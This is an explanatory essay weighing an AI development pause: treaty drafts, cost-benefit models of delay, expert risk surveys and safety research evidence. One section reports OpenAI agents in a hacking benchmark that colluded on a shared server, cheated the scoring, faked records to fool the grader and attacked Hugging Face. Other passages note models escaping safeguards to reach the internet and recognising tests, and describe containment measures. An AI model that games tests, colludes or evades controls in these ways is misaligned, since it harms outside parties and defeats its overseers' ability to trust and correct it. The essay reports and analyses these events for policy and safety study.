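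Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet want such an agreement, and suggest starting with hotlines, shared information and advance notice of large training runs. They also list its drawbacks, which include lost benefits, an end to America's lead and some risk of authoritarianism. They don't discuss how badly the draft fits the argument from consent. Two governments would hold every vote at the start, and other countries could suggest amendments, which the council could ignore. Scher and colleagues expect a small council to act faster, and they may be right, but most of the world would have as little control over the ban as it now has over the companies.

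### Plan A would stop later and at a higher level

*AI 2040*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026 and calls Plan A, also depends on an agreement between the United States and China. It describes year by year what the project thinks governments should do, without predicting that they will do it. In Gan's summary (*Agreements Have a Clock*, 2026), the two countries reach their deal in 2029, pause AI development at the level of top human experts in 2035, and restart it in 2040. The AI Futures Project thinks that without the deal, somebody would have built superintelligence in 2030.

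The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips and move nearly all existing ones into data centres that both sides can inspect. In the early 2030s companies train stronger models there under a limit on capability, which both countries raise at the same rate. They stop when AI matches the best human minds. The plan then puts these systems to work on alignment. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by a contributor to the project, explains that nobody has to trust the AI systems fully, because guards search everyone who leaves the building, the data connections are so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and AIs from rival companies and countries watch one another.

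The scenario's restart date is illustrative rather than a deadline. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the pause can continue indefinitely if researchers haven't solved alignment. The plan therefore shares much of the argument from alignment, but it would use far more capable AI to find the solution.

MIRI's researchers reject that step. Their draft is meant to halt progress before AI can automate AI research. They argue that the first systems as capable as people may not be able to solve alignment quickly, while stronger ones would be more dangerous to use. The systems would also have to be well aligned or firmly controlled while they worked, and they think both are unlikely. Plan A can answer that guards and monitoring only need to contain an AI no smarter than the best people, and that nobody has a better way to do so much research. Neither side can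 test its view without building such a system, which MIRI's researchers think would be a mistake.

Plan A's supporters worry more about a halt that lasts too long. *A short summary of AI 2040* calls a complete and permanent pause "Plan S". *Introducing Plan A* argues that an agreement which achieves nothing for fifty years will probably collapse and leave the world where it started, as the nuclear treaties between America and Russia have collapsed. A country might also hide 1.5 per cent of its chips and use them to build a dangerous AI in little more than a decade. Meanwhile, the cumulative risk from other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, grows. Even five years may be optimistic. In an illustrative model by Gan, two countries lose their reason to cooperate in the second year of a pause unless they monitor each other more cheaply or do safety research together.

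MIRI's researchers concede that their agreement might fail too. They considered dismantling chip factories and existing chips, so that a country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to catch up. They rejected this because people would lose the use of today's AI.

Plan A also promises much more. Daniel Kokotajlo, the head of the AI Futures Project, told Semafor, "We're not exactly de-growthers," and in the scenario AI cures diseases and makes everyone rich well before 2040. The contributor's own essay calls this part a "pleasant fantasy", and the scenario assumes that America makes only good decisions. The plan still carries some danger, because it involves building and using AI that may not be fully aligned. Someone who accepts the argument from consent would have to reject the plan as well, unless the public had agreed to the risk.

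### Surveillance and lost research

The MIRI draft would leave home computers alone, so Andreessen's objection that a ban would need a police state is too broad. Close government supervision also has precedents, since American officials already work full time inside nuclear power stations and slaughterhouses. But the draft would also have governments interview researchers and track where they work, and would let them punish people for publishing ideas. The draft estimates that around 5,000 people do technical work at the leading AI companies. Some 70,000 attend the top conferences, so the number of people monitored would depend on how broadly officials defined the banned research.

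The authors reply that the present course carries a greater risk of tyranny, because an aligned superintelligence might give unrivalled power to whoever controlled it, possibly as few as one to ten people. This reply is weaker than it looks because it applies only if somebody manages to align a superintelligence, which MIRI's researchers think is unlikely. If they are right, the people who built it would lose power along with everyone else. A government that is unsure about alignment could still reasonably worry about both tyranny and humans losing power to a superintelligence.

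They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but defend it here as the only way to keep the training limit effective. The exemption for particular uses would save some of the benefits, but it is hard to apply when a single general-purpose model can help with mathematics, medicine and programming. The draft would restrict research into a better way of training such a model, which might speed up the search for drugs and bring superintelligence closer. If governments had adopted the draft in November 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic could not have trained the models behind the mathematical results of autumn 2026. They probably couldn't have trained the agents that attacked Hugging Face either.

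### How a pause can backfire

A halt that covers only some developers gives the others time to catch up. Scher and colleagues think that if America stopped alone, the closest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. The developers that stopped would then have given up their lead without preventing the danger.

If a pause left chip production alone, companies would go on building data centres and could train a far larger model as soon as the pause ended. Gan assumes that computing capacity doubles every six months, which would make it 16 times as large after a two-year pause. Abilities that would have appeared gradually could then arrive together, leaving less time to study each one. FLI's 2023 letter did not address this. The MIRI draft would let the council limit how many chips factories make each year, and would keep the ceiling on training in place until its members agreed to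 raise it. Plan A avoids a sudden jump by having both countries raise their limit in steps.

Waiting also makes a treaty harder to enforce, because the treaty has to deal with whatever AI already exists. The MIRI researchers assumed in their draft that the models of August 2025 could not do much to advance AI research, so companies could keep running them fairly freely. METR has since attributed most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI. If that is right, inspectors would now also have to check what existing models were working on, which the MIRI researchers say is much harder than detecting a training run.

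### Would a pause in 2023 have come too early?

Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have come before there was much to study, and he is probably right about alignment research. But the letter's signers had asked for time to write safety rules, which did not require better models. Developers did some of this without pausing. Anthropic published its first conditional commitments in September 2023, and OpenAI published its own in December. However, the developers wrote these rules themselves, and the signers had wanted independent experts to oversee them.

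An early pause would also have been easier to enforce, because there were far fewer chips to find. Governments could have used the time to develop ways of checking each other's data centres. Those methods were still under development in the autumn of 2026, a member of the team behind the ten-year proposal told Nautilus.

By Amodei's own account, current models are now worth studying, which weakens the objection to a pause. The argument that researchers would learn more from the next generation could also be made about every generation after it. Scher and colleagues would stop early because nobody can tell in advance which training run will produce a model too dangerous to study.

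## What a delay costs and what it buys

About 170,000 people die every day, mostly of illness and old age. If superintelligence could prevent these deaths, about 62 million people would die for each year it was delayed. Several philosophers and economists have tried to calculate how much a delay would have to improve safety to justify those deaths. The delays they consider justified range from none to millions of years, mainly because they disagree about whose lives to count and how much a very long or very rich life is worth.

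### The comparison with surgery

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery, where a patient who refuses the operation still has the disease. People who fear superintelligence often compare the race to build it to Russian roulette instead, which a person can safely refuse to play.

He starts with a choice between launching superintelligence today and never launching it. A launch either kills everyone immediately or succeeds and makes people live longer. He counts only people who are already alive, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. Let m₀ be a person's yearly chance of dying without superintelligence and m₁ the chance after a successful launch, and let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of a year of life before and after. Someone with a constant yearly chance m of dying lives another 1/m years on average. Launching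 therefore gives people more life, adjusted for quality, if the risk that it kills everyone is below

1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

People alive today have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom assumes that after a successful launch they would die no more often than healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries do now, which would give them about 1,400 years. If those years were no better than today's, the acceptable risk would be 1 − 40/1,400, or 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the acceptable risk would fall to 1 − 40/60, or one third.

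The 97 per cent depends on valuing a year of life a thousand years from now as highly as next year. With a discount of 3 per cent a year, which Bostrom uses elsewhere in the paper, it falls to 44 per cent. It also depends on adding up years of life regardless of who gets them. Bostrom notes that the risk can stand for the expected share of people who die. If a launch were certain to kill 97 of every 100 people and give the other three 1,400 years each, the survivors would have 4,200 years between them, compared with 4,000 for all 100 without a launch. The formula would therefore favour launching, though hardly anyone would accept that on behalf of the 97.

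### How long to wait

People could also launch superintelligence later, after safety research had reduced the risk. Let p₀ be the risk of launching today and g the fraction of the remaining risk that research removes each year. Bostrom turns g into a continuous rate, r = −ln(1 − g), where ln is the natural logarithm. The delay that gives people now alive the longest expected life is then

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

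If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch immediately.

Suppose that launching today would carry a 40 per cent risk and that research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Then r is 0.1054, m₀ is 0.025 (one in 40) and m₁ is 0.0007 (one in 1,400). The best delay is

(1/0.1054) × ln(0.4 × 0.1304 / 0.0243) ≈ 7.25 years

This agrees with Bostrom's finding that the best delay is usually less than ten years. By the launch date the risk would have fallen to 19 per cent. Another year of research would lower it by about two percentage points, but 2.5 per cent of people would die during that year, and a successful launch would have saved most of them.

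The same formula gives these results for other rates of progress:

| Share of remaining risk that research removes each year | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | None | 40 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 4.5 years | 32 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 7.3 years | 19 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 3.6 years | 3 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 1.6 years | 1 per cent |

The longest delays are justified when safety research progresses at a moderate rate. Very fast progress soon makes the risk low enough to launch, while with very slow progress, people die during a delay that barely reduces the risk.

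Changing other assumptions moves the date by a few years. In the example, a discount of 3 per cent a year lengthens the delay from 7.3 years to 9.2, because the centuries of extra life are worth less. If life after a successful launch were also twice as good, the delay would fall to 4.6 years.

The figure for deaths is a more serious problem. A one-in-40 chance of dying each year would mean about 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the real number. Bostrom's 40 years is a reasonable average, but he spreads the deaths evenly over time, whereas most people now alive will die several decades from now. Fewer people would therefore die during a short delay than his formula implies. With today's real death rate, about 0.76 per cent a year, the best delay in the example rises from 7.3 years to about 18, and the risk at launch falls to 6 per cent. The right figure is somewhere in between,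 because the death rate among people now alive will rise as they get older.

At the actual death rate, a year's delay is worth it for people now alive if it lowers the risk of extinction by about three quarters of a percentage point, even if superintelligence would have ended all death on its first day. If ending death would have taken longer, a smaller reduction in risk would be enough.

The delay that is best on average is not best for everyone. In the same example, someone with ten years left to live would do best to launch immediately, despite the 40 per cent risk, while someone with 60 years left would do best to wait nearly 11 years. Bostrom thinks that giving extra weight to the worst off would favour an earlier launch, because poor, old and sick people have less to lose and less time to wait. The best delay would be significantly longer if people who reach about 70 have had a full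 life and gain little from more years. Bostrom rejects this view, arguing that people tire of old age because of the illness and loneliness that come with it.

### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once a system capable of becoming superintelligent exists. Until then, researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Afterward, they can study the system directly and use it to help with the research. He expects very rapid progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and then a slowdown as the easier problems run out.

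He therefore advises developers to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", moving quickly until they have such a system and then pausing before they deploy it at full scale. In most of his scenarios, the best pause lasts between a few months and a few years. In some, he would also speed up the first stage to reach the productive period of research sooner.

A fixed launch date is less useful if nobody knows how dangerous the system is, so Bostrom also considers a series of safety tests. In his model, a system with a 20 per cent risk of causing catastrophe has a one in five chance of failing each test. Developers launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. Even under these assumptions, the tests rarely distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one. They would be even less informative for a system that, like Astra, can often recognise a test.

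The advice also assumes that somebody can stop at the right moment and will use the time well. Bostrom says his calculations do not support any particular policy by themselves, and he lists more than a dozen ways a pause could go wrong. A pause with an exemption for national security might move the work into secret military projects. A pause too early might seem pointless and make people less willing to pause again. A pause meant to be short might never end. He compares this to a swimmer who intends to get into cold water but keeps putting it off. If leaders were always healthy and middle-aged, each generation of them might prefer to leave the risk to the next.

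He thinks a pause is safest when the leading developer gives up some of its lead, because the pause then ends by itself when a rival catches up. But such a pause can last only as long as the lead, which he estimates at a few months, and he often calculates that a longer wait would be better.

### Counting people who are not yet born

Bostrom was once best known for the opposite conclusion, that reducing the risk of extinction could justify a very long delay. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he counted everyone who might ever live. If humanity survives, it could last for billions of years and settle other star systems, so extinction would be a far greater loss than the deaths of the people alive at the time. He calculated that lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years. In a future a billion years long, a delay of 10 million years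 loses 1 per cent of the time, which equals the expected loss from a one-percentage-point risk of extinction.

The two papers are consistent because they are based on different views of whose interests count. But a small concern for later generations changes the 2026 result a great deal. If people now alive would give up a tenth of their expected lifespan to protect later generations, they would wait about 17 years instead of seven in the example above, using Bostrom's death rate. The risk of extinction at launch would then fall from 19 per cent to 6 per cent.

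Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, accuses Bostrom of setting up a "motte-and-bailey", in which he can make the bold claim that humanity should hurry and, when challenged, retreat to the modest claim that he has only worked out what follows from one moral view. Häggström thinks Bostrom is responsible for publishing this analysis first and leaving future generations for later work, which an AI catastrophe might prevent him from writing.

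Bostrom has told other critics that he doesn't hold the person-affecting view on its own, but that it may form part of a better one. He argues that governments are closer to this view than to counting all possible people equally, since they spend far more on their present citizens than on preventing climate change or storing nuclear waste. That describes their budgets fairly, but a government that cares less about future people may still care a great deal that some exist, so the comparison doesn't support leaving them out altogether.

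Häggström also objects that most people would never accept a high risk of extinction for a chance to live to 1,000. He doesn't think Bostrom can dismiss this as confusion about what they really want, and he would require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone launched a superintelligence. Bostrom thinks people's concern for their families roughly cancels out, because grandparents who would delay superintelligence for their grandchildren's sake have grandchildren who would speed it up for theirs. But this argument doesn't cover people who want humanity to continue, or who simply don't want a much longer life.

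Some readers complained that Bostrom's paper neglects other ways to extend life, and he agrees that these matter. If people became confident that medicine without superintelligence would cut the rate of age-related decline by 90 per cent within five years, he thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years, since most people now alive would survive the wait. Faster research on ageing would therefore greatly reduce the number of deaths during a long pause.

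### How much risk wealth would justify

Economists usually assume that each extra pound matters less to a rich person than to a poor one. How quickly the value of extra money falls determines how much danger people should accept in exchange for growth. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) imagines a planner who chooses how many years to use a powerful AI that raises incomes but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The planner multiplies the probability that humanity survives by the value of the lives people would then have.

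In his example, AI makes the economy grow by 10 per cent a year and carries a 1 per cent yearly risk of extinction. A year of life at today's income is worth about six times what a person spends in a year. If every doubling of income is equally valuable, a year of life at c times today's income is worth 6 + ln(c). Running the AI for one more year adds 0.10 to this value, and the planner stops when that gain falls to 1 per cent of the value. This happens after 40 years, when the value reaches 10. If people survive, they are then about 55 times as rich, but the chance that everyone has died by then is one in three.

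Now suppose each doubling of income is worth half as much as the one before. Relative risk aversion, economists' measure of how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer, is 1 in the first case and 2 in this one, and both are common assumptions. A year of life is then worth 7 − 1/c, and the planner stops after about four and a half years, with incomes 57 per cent higher and a total risk of 4 per cent. Unlimited wealth could raise the value of a year only from 6 to 7, so no amount of money could justify a risk above one in seven.

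Growiec and Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds a similar divide in a model where the danger rises as the economy grows. When risk aversion is above 1, the planner tolerates very little risk of extinction, however fast AI makes the economy grow.

Extra money is worth less to people as they get richer, but Jones finds that the planner would accept much more risk if AI also reduced mortality. Under Bostrom's formula, if AI halved the death rate and changed nothing else, it would double the time people had left, and a risk of up to 50 per cent would be acceptable. The argument for hurrying therefore depends much more on curing disease than on making people rich.

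In Jones's model, the planner chooses how long to run the AI but cannot wait until it is safer. Tom Houlden added the option to wait in a post, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (2024). In August 2025 he reported an error in his code: it had stopped at the best answer near its starting point without checking the others. After the correction, a pause came out best under some of the model's settings.

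### The danger of standing still

A delay also leaves the world exposed to other dangers. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) uses a distinction from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A *state hazard* builds up for as long as the world stays in a dangerous condition, such as the risk of nuclear war while countries keep nuclear weapons. A *step hazard* comes with a particular advance, such as the creation of the first superintelligence. Waiting adds state hazard, but it may make the step to superintelligence less dangerous.

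McAleese guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research would lower this by about one percentage point. Asteroids, volcanoes and other natural disasters add only about 0.0001 percentage points of risk a year, so a delay would be well worth it if they were the only other danger. Wars and engineered pandemics are more likely, but hurrying would make humanity safer only if all the other dangers together added more than one point a year. McAleese calls these figures very uncertain, but the estimated one-point reduction is more than the three quarters of a point needed to make a year's delay worthwhile for people now alive.

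*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) gives the best general argument that speed can reduce danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner object that many economists treat standing still as perfectly safe, which is wrong if a risky technology already exists. Suppose the world has to pass through a stage with a 1 per cent yearly risk of destruction. The chance of disaster is 39 per cent if the stage lasts 50 years and 22 per cent if it lasts 25. Goff (2025) explains that the total risk is the area under a curve of yearly risk, and that faster progress squeezes the curve into less time. Faster progress may still raise the danger in the next few years.

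Their second reason is that richer societies will pay more for safety. Pollution, for example, often rises as a country industrialises and falls once people can afford to clean it up. With faster growth, the safer period arrives sooner. The December 2024 version of the paper concludes that speeding up technology usually increases total risk only when policy fails badly or when speed is itself dangerous.

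That second exception matters a great deal for AI. If an advance is equally dangerous whenever it happens, making it sooner doesn't change the total step hazard. But if doubling the pace of advances more than doubles the danger each year, faster growth adds risk, according to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026). Amodei's case for pacing is of this kind, since he thinks AI is improving too fast for safety work to keep up. Trammell and Aschenbrenner still find that some growth is safer than none as long as any state hazard exists.

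Their result also concerns faster progress in technology as a whole, so an accelerationist can't simply apply it to frontier AI. A policy that sped up AI while vaccines and secure software arrived at their usual pace would bring the danger sooner but not the protection. The argument fits Buterin's programme of speeding up defences better than it fits Andreessen's.

### A ceiling on danger and a limit on delay

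Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, applies the distinction between state and step hazard to a single AI company. He asks whether a regulator could promise both a *risk ceiling* and a *development deadline*. The ceiling limits the chance each month of a catastrophe, by which he means an irreversible loss of human control over AI. The deadline limits how late any advance may arrive, so that a rival does not overtake the company.

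His calculation starts when an AI can do all of a company's software engineering and ends when AI outperforms the best human experts at nearly every mental task. The company divides its compute between serving customers, improving its models and safety research. The monthly hazard is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × Ḟ] × e^(−S)

Slowing AI development makes people safer only if the stock of safety knowledge, S, grows enough in the meantime. The state hazard, h, is the monthly danger from the existence of the company's best model. The step hazard, k, is the danger from each unit of improvement in that model's capability, F. A slowdown lowers Ḟ, the rate at which F grows. The danger from each unit of progress stays the same, but that progress takes more months, so more of the monthly danger accumulates. Growth in S can offset this, because each increase of about 0.69 halves both hazards.

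At full speed, Gan's scenario takes 18 months and has a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. The company may finish up to 12 months late, which gives it 30 months. Three companies share a hazard ceiling of 0.049 a month, about a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe. Without safety research, the final model's state hazard would be 57 times as high. The company would have to halve that hazard almost six times, which would take at least 17 months even if it devoted all its compute to safety. It could therefore keep its promises on both the deadline and the hazard only if safety research were at least 57 per cent as productive as Gan assumes.

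He then describes a plan he calls *learn-then-replay*. For the first 12 months, the company stops improving its models and uses all its compute for safety research. It then follows its original path a year late. Compute quadruples each year in the scenario, so the company needs only an eighth of its compute to make the progress that would have taken half its compute a year earlier. It uses the rest for more safety research.

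This plan fulfils both promises if safety research is at least 69 per cent as productive as Gan assumes. At exactly that level, the chance of catastrophe is 8 per cent, compared with 75 per cent at full speed under his standard assumptions. Customers lose 13 per cent of the value they would have received over five years. That average understates the difficulty, because they receive nothing for the first 30 months. A company would probably lose most of its customers, and Gan's calculation leaves out investors and competitors, who might refuse to wait. If safety research were as productive as he assumes, a version with seven and a half months of safety work would also leave an 8 per cent risk, and customers would lose 4 per cent of the five-year value.

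Slowing down without making progress on safety can be worse than not slowing down. One proposal would reserve minimum shares of compute for customers and for safety research. In Gan's version, safety research gets 25 per cent and work on stronger models only about 8 per cent, which delays the final milestone by a year. If the safety research yielded nothing, the chance of catastrophe would rise by more than five percentage points, because people would spend longer living with dangerous models. A regulator would need to limit the total as well as the monthly amount, because a company that stayed exactly at the monthly ceiling for 30 months would have a 77 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe.

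Gan and Bostrom disagree about the best time to pause. In Gan's main scenario, a 12-month pause works best at the beginning, when the model is still fairly safe to keep running and anything researchers learn protects every later model. That pause lowers the risk from 75 per cent to 15. If stronger models make safety research three times as productive and half of the early knowledge goes out of date, the best time to pause is about nine months in, but the gain over pausing immediately is small (a 27 per cent risk instead of 30). A pause in the last two months or so generally increases the risk, because by then the model is too dangerous to keep running while researchers study it. Bostrom's advice to pause late therefore depends on having a system that researchers can study safely.

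Gan calls his scenario's figures "judgments, not estimates". The 75 per cent risk comes from the AI Futures Project. He notes that the forecasting group Samotsvety put the risk of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100 at 25 per cent, and that AI researchers in surveys typically put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5 to 10 per cent. The Project also judged that a system of outside risk assessments would lower the risk from 75 per cent to about 40. To set his figure for how productive safety research is, Gan treated that system as a 12-month pause and calculated how productive the research would have to be to produce the same fall. Because he assumed a large reduction at the start, his results aren't evidence that a pause would reduce the risk that much.

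His scenario also ends before AI goes far beyond human experts, and he counts the services lost to delay but not the people who die of diseases that AI might have cured. Those deaths make little difference to the comparison if the risk is anywhere near 75 per cent. If the risk at full speed is only 5 per cent, a year's delay would have to remove about a seventh of that risk to make up for the people who died during it, even on Bostrom's hopeful view of what superintelligence could have done for them.

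## How great the danger is and whether safety research can use extra time

A year's delay makes the most sense if the next models are very dangerous and a year of research would make them much safer. Nobody knows how likely a catastrophe is, and Gan notes that nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger. People on all sides argue instead from incidents, a few experiments, figures on the speed of AI research, and expert opinion.

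### What OpenAI's agents did in July

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code, working alone and without internet access. Some of the tasks may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another were among those 198.

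Agents that were stuck found a way to leave messages for each other on a shared server. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, studied what followed. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the codes without doing the tasks. But they believed the scoring program would read a record of their actions and reject any code obtained by cheating. They spent days looking for ways to fool it, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the program worked. The attack gained them nothing, because OpenAI's version of the program never checked how an agent had got its code.

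More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack quickly joined in, although they knew they were breaking the rules and, according to Wijk and colleagues, realised it was unethical. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, and a few acted as recruiters, pressing them to do so. A single agent probably could not have achieved as much. In experiments listed on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, teams of agents also produced more effective but less aligned solutions than individual agents did.

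People who have studied the attack disagree about how alarming it is. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026). Ajeya Cotra, giving her personal view in Planned Obsolescence, called it a major warning shot that might be the last. Both may be right. In about 7 per cent of the records, agents had faked entries to test how to fool the scoring program, but Greenblatt (2026) writes in a shorter post that the agents only rarely seemed to want to deceive people. A system can still do great harm without wanting to, and these agents put a test score ahead of rules they understood.

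OpenAI's explanation is fairly ordinary, which is encouraging. The company found that cheating and unauthorised messaging had become more common during one of the training runs behind the model, and that training had reinforced the cheating. Developers can look for such behaviour and stop rewarding it. But Amodei says that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, and the break-ins by Claude and Gemini during their own tests are examples.

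OpenAI also missed chances to stop its agents. One of its teams had seen them leaving messages in late May, but the people who dealt with a server failure in early July did not know what those messages meant. They rebuilt the server, which happened to erase the agents' message board, but the agents had made a new one by 8 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such missed signs. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that known methods of control would have prevented the attack. If they are right, break-outs should become rare once companies isolate their agents properly. The early evidence is discouraging, because OpenAI promised tighter isolation in August but paused training in September after another of its models got around safeguards to reach the internet.

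Wijk and colleagues could not say what stronger agents would have done. They had six days at OpenAI and looked mostly at a single week, and their agreement with the company did not cover its safeguards. OpenAI could redact information, though the investigators say it removed nothing important without a notice. According to The Decoder, METR wants future investigations to establish whether particular training runs caused the misbehaviour and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The answers would be more useful for judging the next model than the number of agents that joined the attack.

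### A biology trial with last year's models

Many people worry more about amateurs using AI to make a biological weapon than about escaped agents. A randomised trial published in 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested part of that fear. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a set of tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. About half could use AI models and the internet, and the rest could use only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of the internet-only group. The difference was not statistically significant.

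Those percentages represent four people and five people. With so few finishing, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, and in a pooled analysis its estimated success on a typical task was 1.4 times the other group's. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.6, so AI may have reduced people's success by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

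The result is mildly reassuring about the models of mid-2025. It doesn't show what the much stronger models of late 2026 could do for the same beginners, or what any model could do for a trained biologist, who would know which questions to ask and could spot a bad answer. A larger trial with current models would be slow and expensive, but it would answer the question about beginners, at least until newer models were released.

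### How much AI research AI is doing

Amodei's other reason for alarm is speed. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Led" means that Claude did the work under human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to rate Claude's share of each piece of work, so the figure needs an outside check. The same month, OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern", a system able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But people had stepped in on more than half of the successful tasks that took its agents four to eight hours.

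Claude may lead a large share of research without making it much faster. Suppose research is a series of steps and Claude leads the steps that used to take 26 per cent of the time. If those steps now took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would go 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast. AI would have to eliminate half the time to double the pace. Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead, so the real gain could be larger, but the company's percentage is not enough to calculate how much larger.

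Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many benchmarks into one capability score. The best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That is about 16 points a year, against a trend of 14 or 15 since 2024, so the pace had not doubled for any sustained period by then. METR's more recent finding that Anthropic's models had begun to improve about twice as fast covers only one company and well-specified tasks. If the acceleration is general and lasts, Epoch's score should show it within a year or so. Companies could help by using the same definition of AI-led work and letting outsiders measure how long similar projects take with and without AI.

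### What experts believe

There are no past cases of AI causing human extinction from which to calculate the risk, so people ask experts to estimate it. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023. The median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. When another question asked about the same outcome resulting from people's inability to control AI, the median was 10 per cent. These answers are inconsistent as probabilities, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause the outcome. Depending on the question, 38 to 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

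Other groups give much lower figures. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions on other subjects, put it at 0.38 per cent, and months of discussion barely narrowed the gap. The superforecasters' record covers events a few years ahead, so it's unclear how well they can predict the rest of the century. Both surveys took place before the incidents of 2026.

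By the calculation based on today's death rate, a year's delay is worthwhile for people now alive if it lowers the risk of extinction by about three quarters of a percentage point. If the whole risk is 0.38 per cent, as the superforecasters estimate, no delay could lower it that much. That is a reason not to wait at all, unless one also cares about future generations or thinks superintelligence would save fewer lives. The decision depends on how much safety research can achieve if the AI researchers' estimate is right.

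Predictions of when AI will match people vary just as widely. Grace and colleagues found that researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but gave the same odds of machines being able to take over every job only by 2116. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of spring 2026, the median expert expected artificial general intelligence, under a demanding definition, in 2050, assuming it arrives this century. The Institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. In July, the forecast on Metaculus was October 2032, under the site's own definition. 80,000 Hours reports that one of Anthropic's co-founders thinks AI could be improving itself without human involvement as soon as 2027.

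Another survey won't resolve this disagreement, so it would be better to ask the same people to predict events in the next year or two, such as whether an escaped AI agent will cause a billion dollars of damage, and then give more weight to those who turn out to be right.

### Was there enough to study in 2023?

Even if the danger is great, extra time helps only if safety researchers can use it. Amodei argues that they could not have used it well in 2023 but could now.

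The attack on Hugging Face supports his view about current models. Nobody could have used a chatbot from 2023 to study how hundreds of agents recruit one another to cheat. OpenAI has identified four patterns behind the attack, which give researchers specific problems to work on: cheating to get a better score, refusing to give up on impossible tasks, communicating without permission, and taking on other agents' goals.

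He is less convincing about 2023. Researchers, including some at Anthropic, had already documented sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Others were studying jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. Both problems were still on the list in August 2026, when Anthropic tested whether AI could do alignment research by itself.

### What automated researchers could fix

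In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten common faults to repair, including deception, sycophancy, power seeking and leaking private information. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on each fault. Each agent read the research literature, proposed a training method, applied it to a small model for about half an hour, and saw how much the model had improved. It could then build on its own results and those of the other four, for up to 48 hours. The agents never saw the test questions and could not copy behaviour from a stronger model. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made the small model clearly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

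They measured success on each test by how much of the distance to a perfect score a method covered:

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

If a model is honest in 40 per cent of cases and training raises that to 70 per cent, the method has closed half the gap to 100 per cent. Each fault had between three and five tests, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares closed. Because the shares are multiplied together, the mean is zero if any one of them is zero, so an agent could not succeed by improving the model on only one or two tests.

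According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the fault. Their best methods also worked on a test the agents had not known about and on models up to 4.7 times as large. This weakens Amodei's comparison of early alignment research to experiments on bacteria. The small models in the study were far weaker than today's frontier models, but what the agents learned from them carried over to somewhat stronger ones.

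The agents' results are not directly comparable with those of human researchers, and Chen and colleagues do not treat them as such. Anthropic says that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap on deception and that people closed 20 per cent, but the agents' figure comes from the best of about 150 attempts in each run, while the human figure is the average of six people's single attempts. Claude's best method beat the best human proposal by a much smaller margin, 20 per cent. The 28 people who took part worked on seven of the ten faults, had up to eight hours each and could not revise their ideas after seeing a result. The difference in cost may matter more, since an agent costs roughly $4 an hour to run and the researchers were paid $150.

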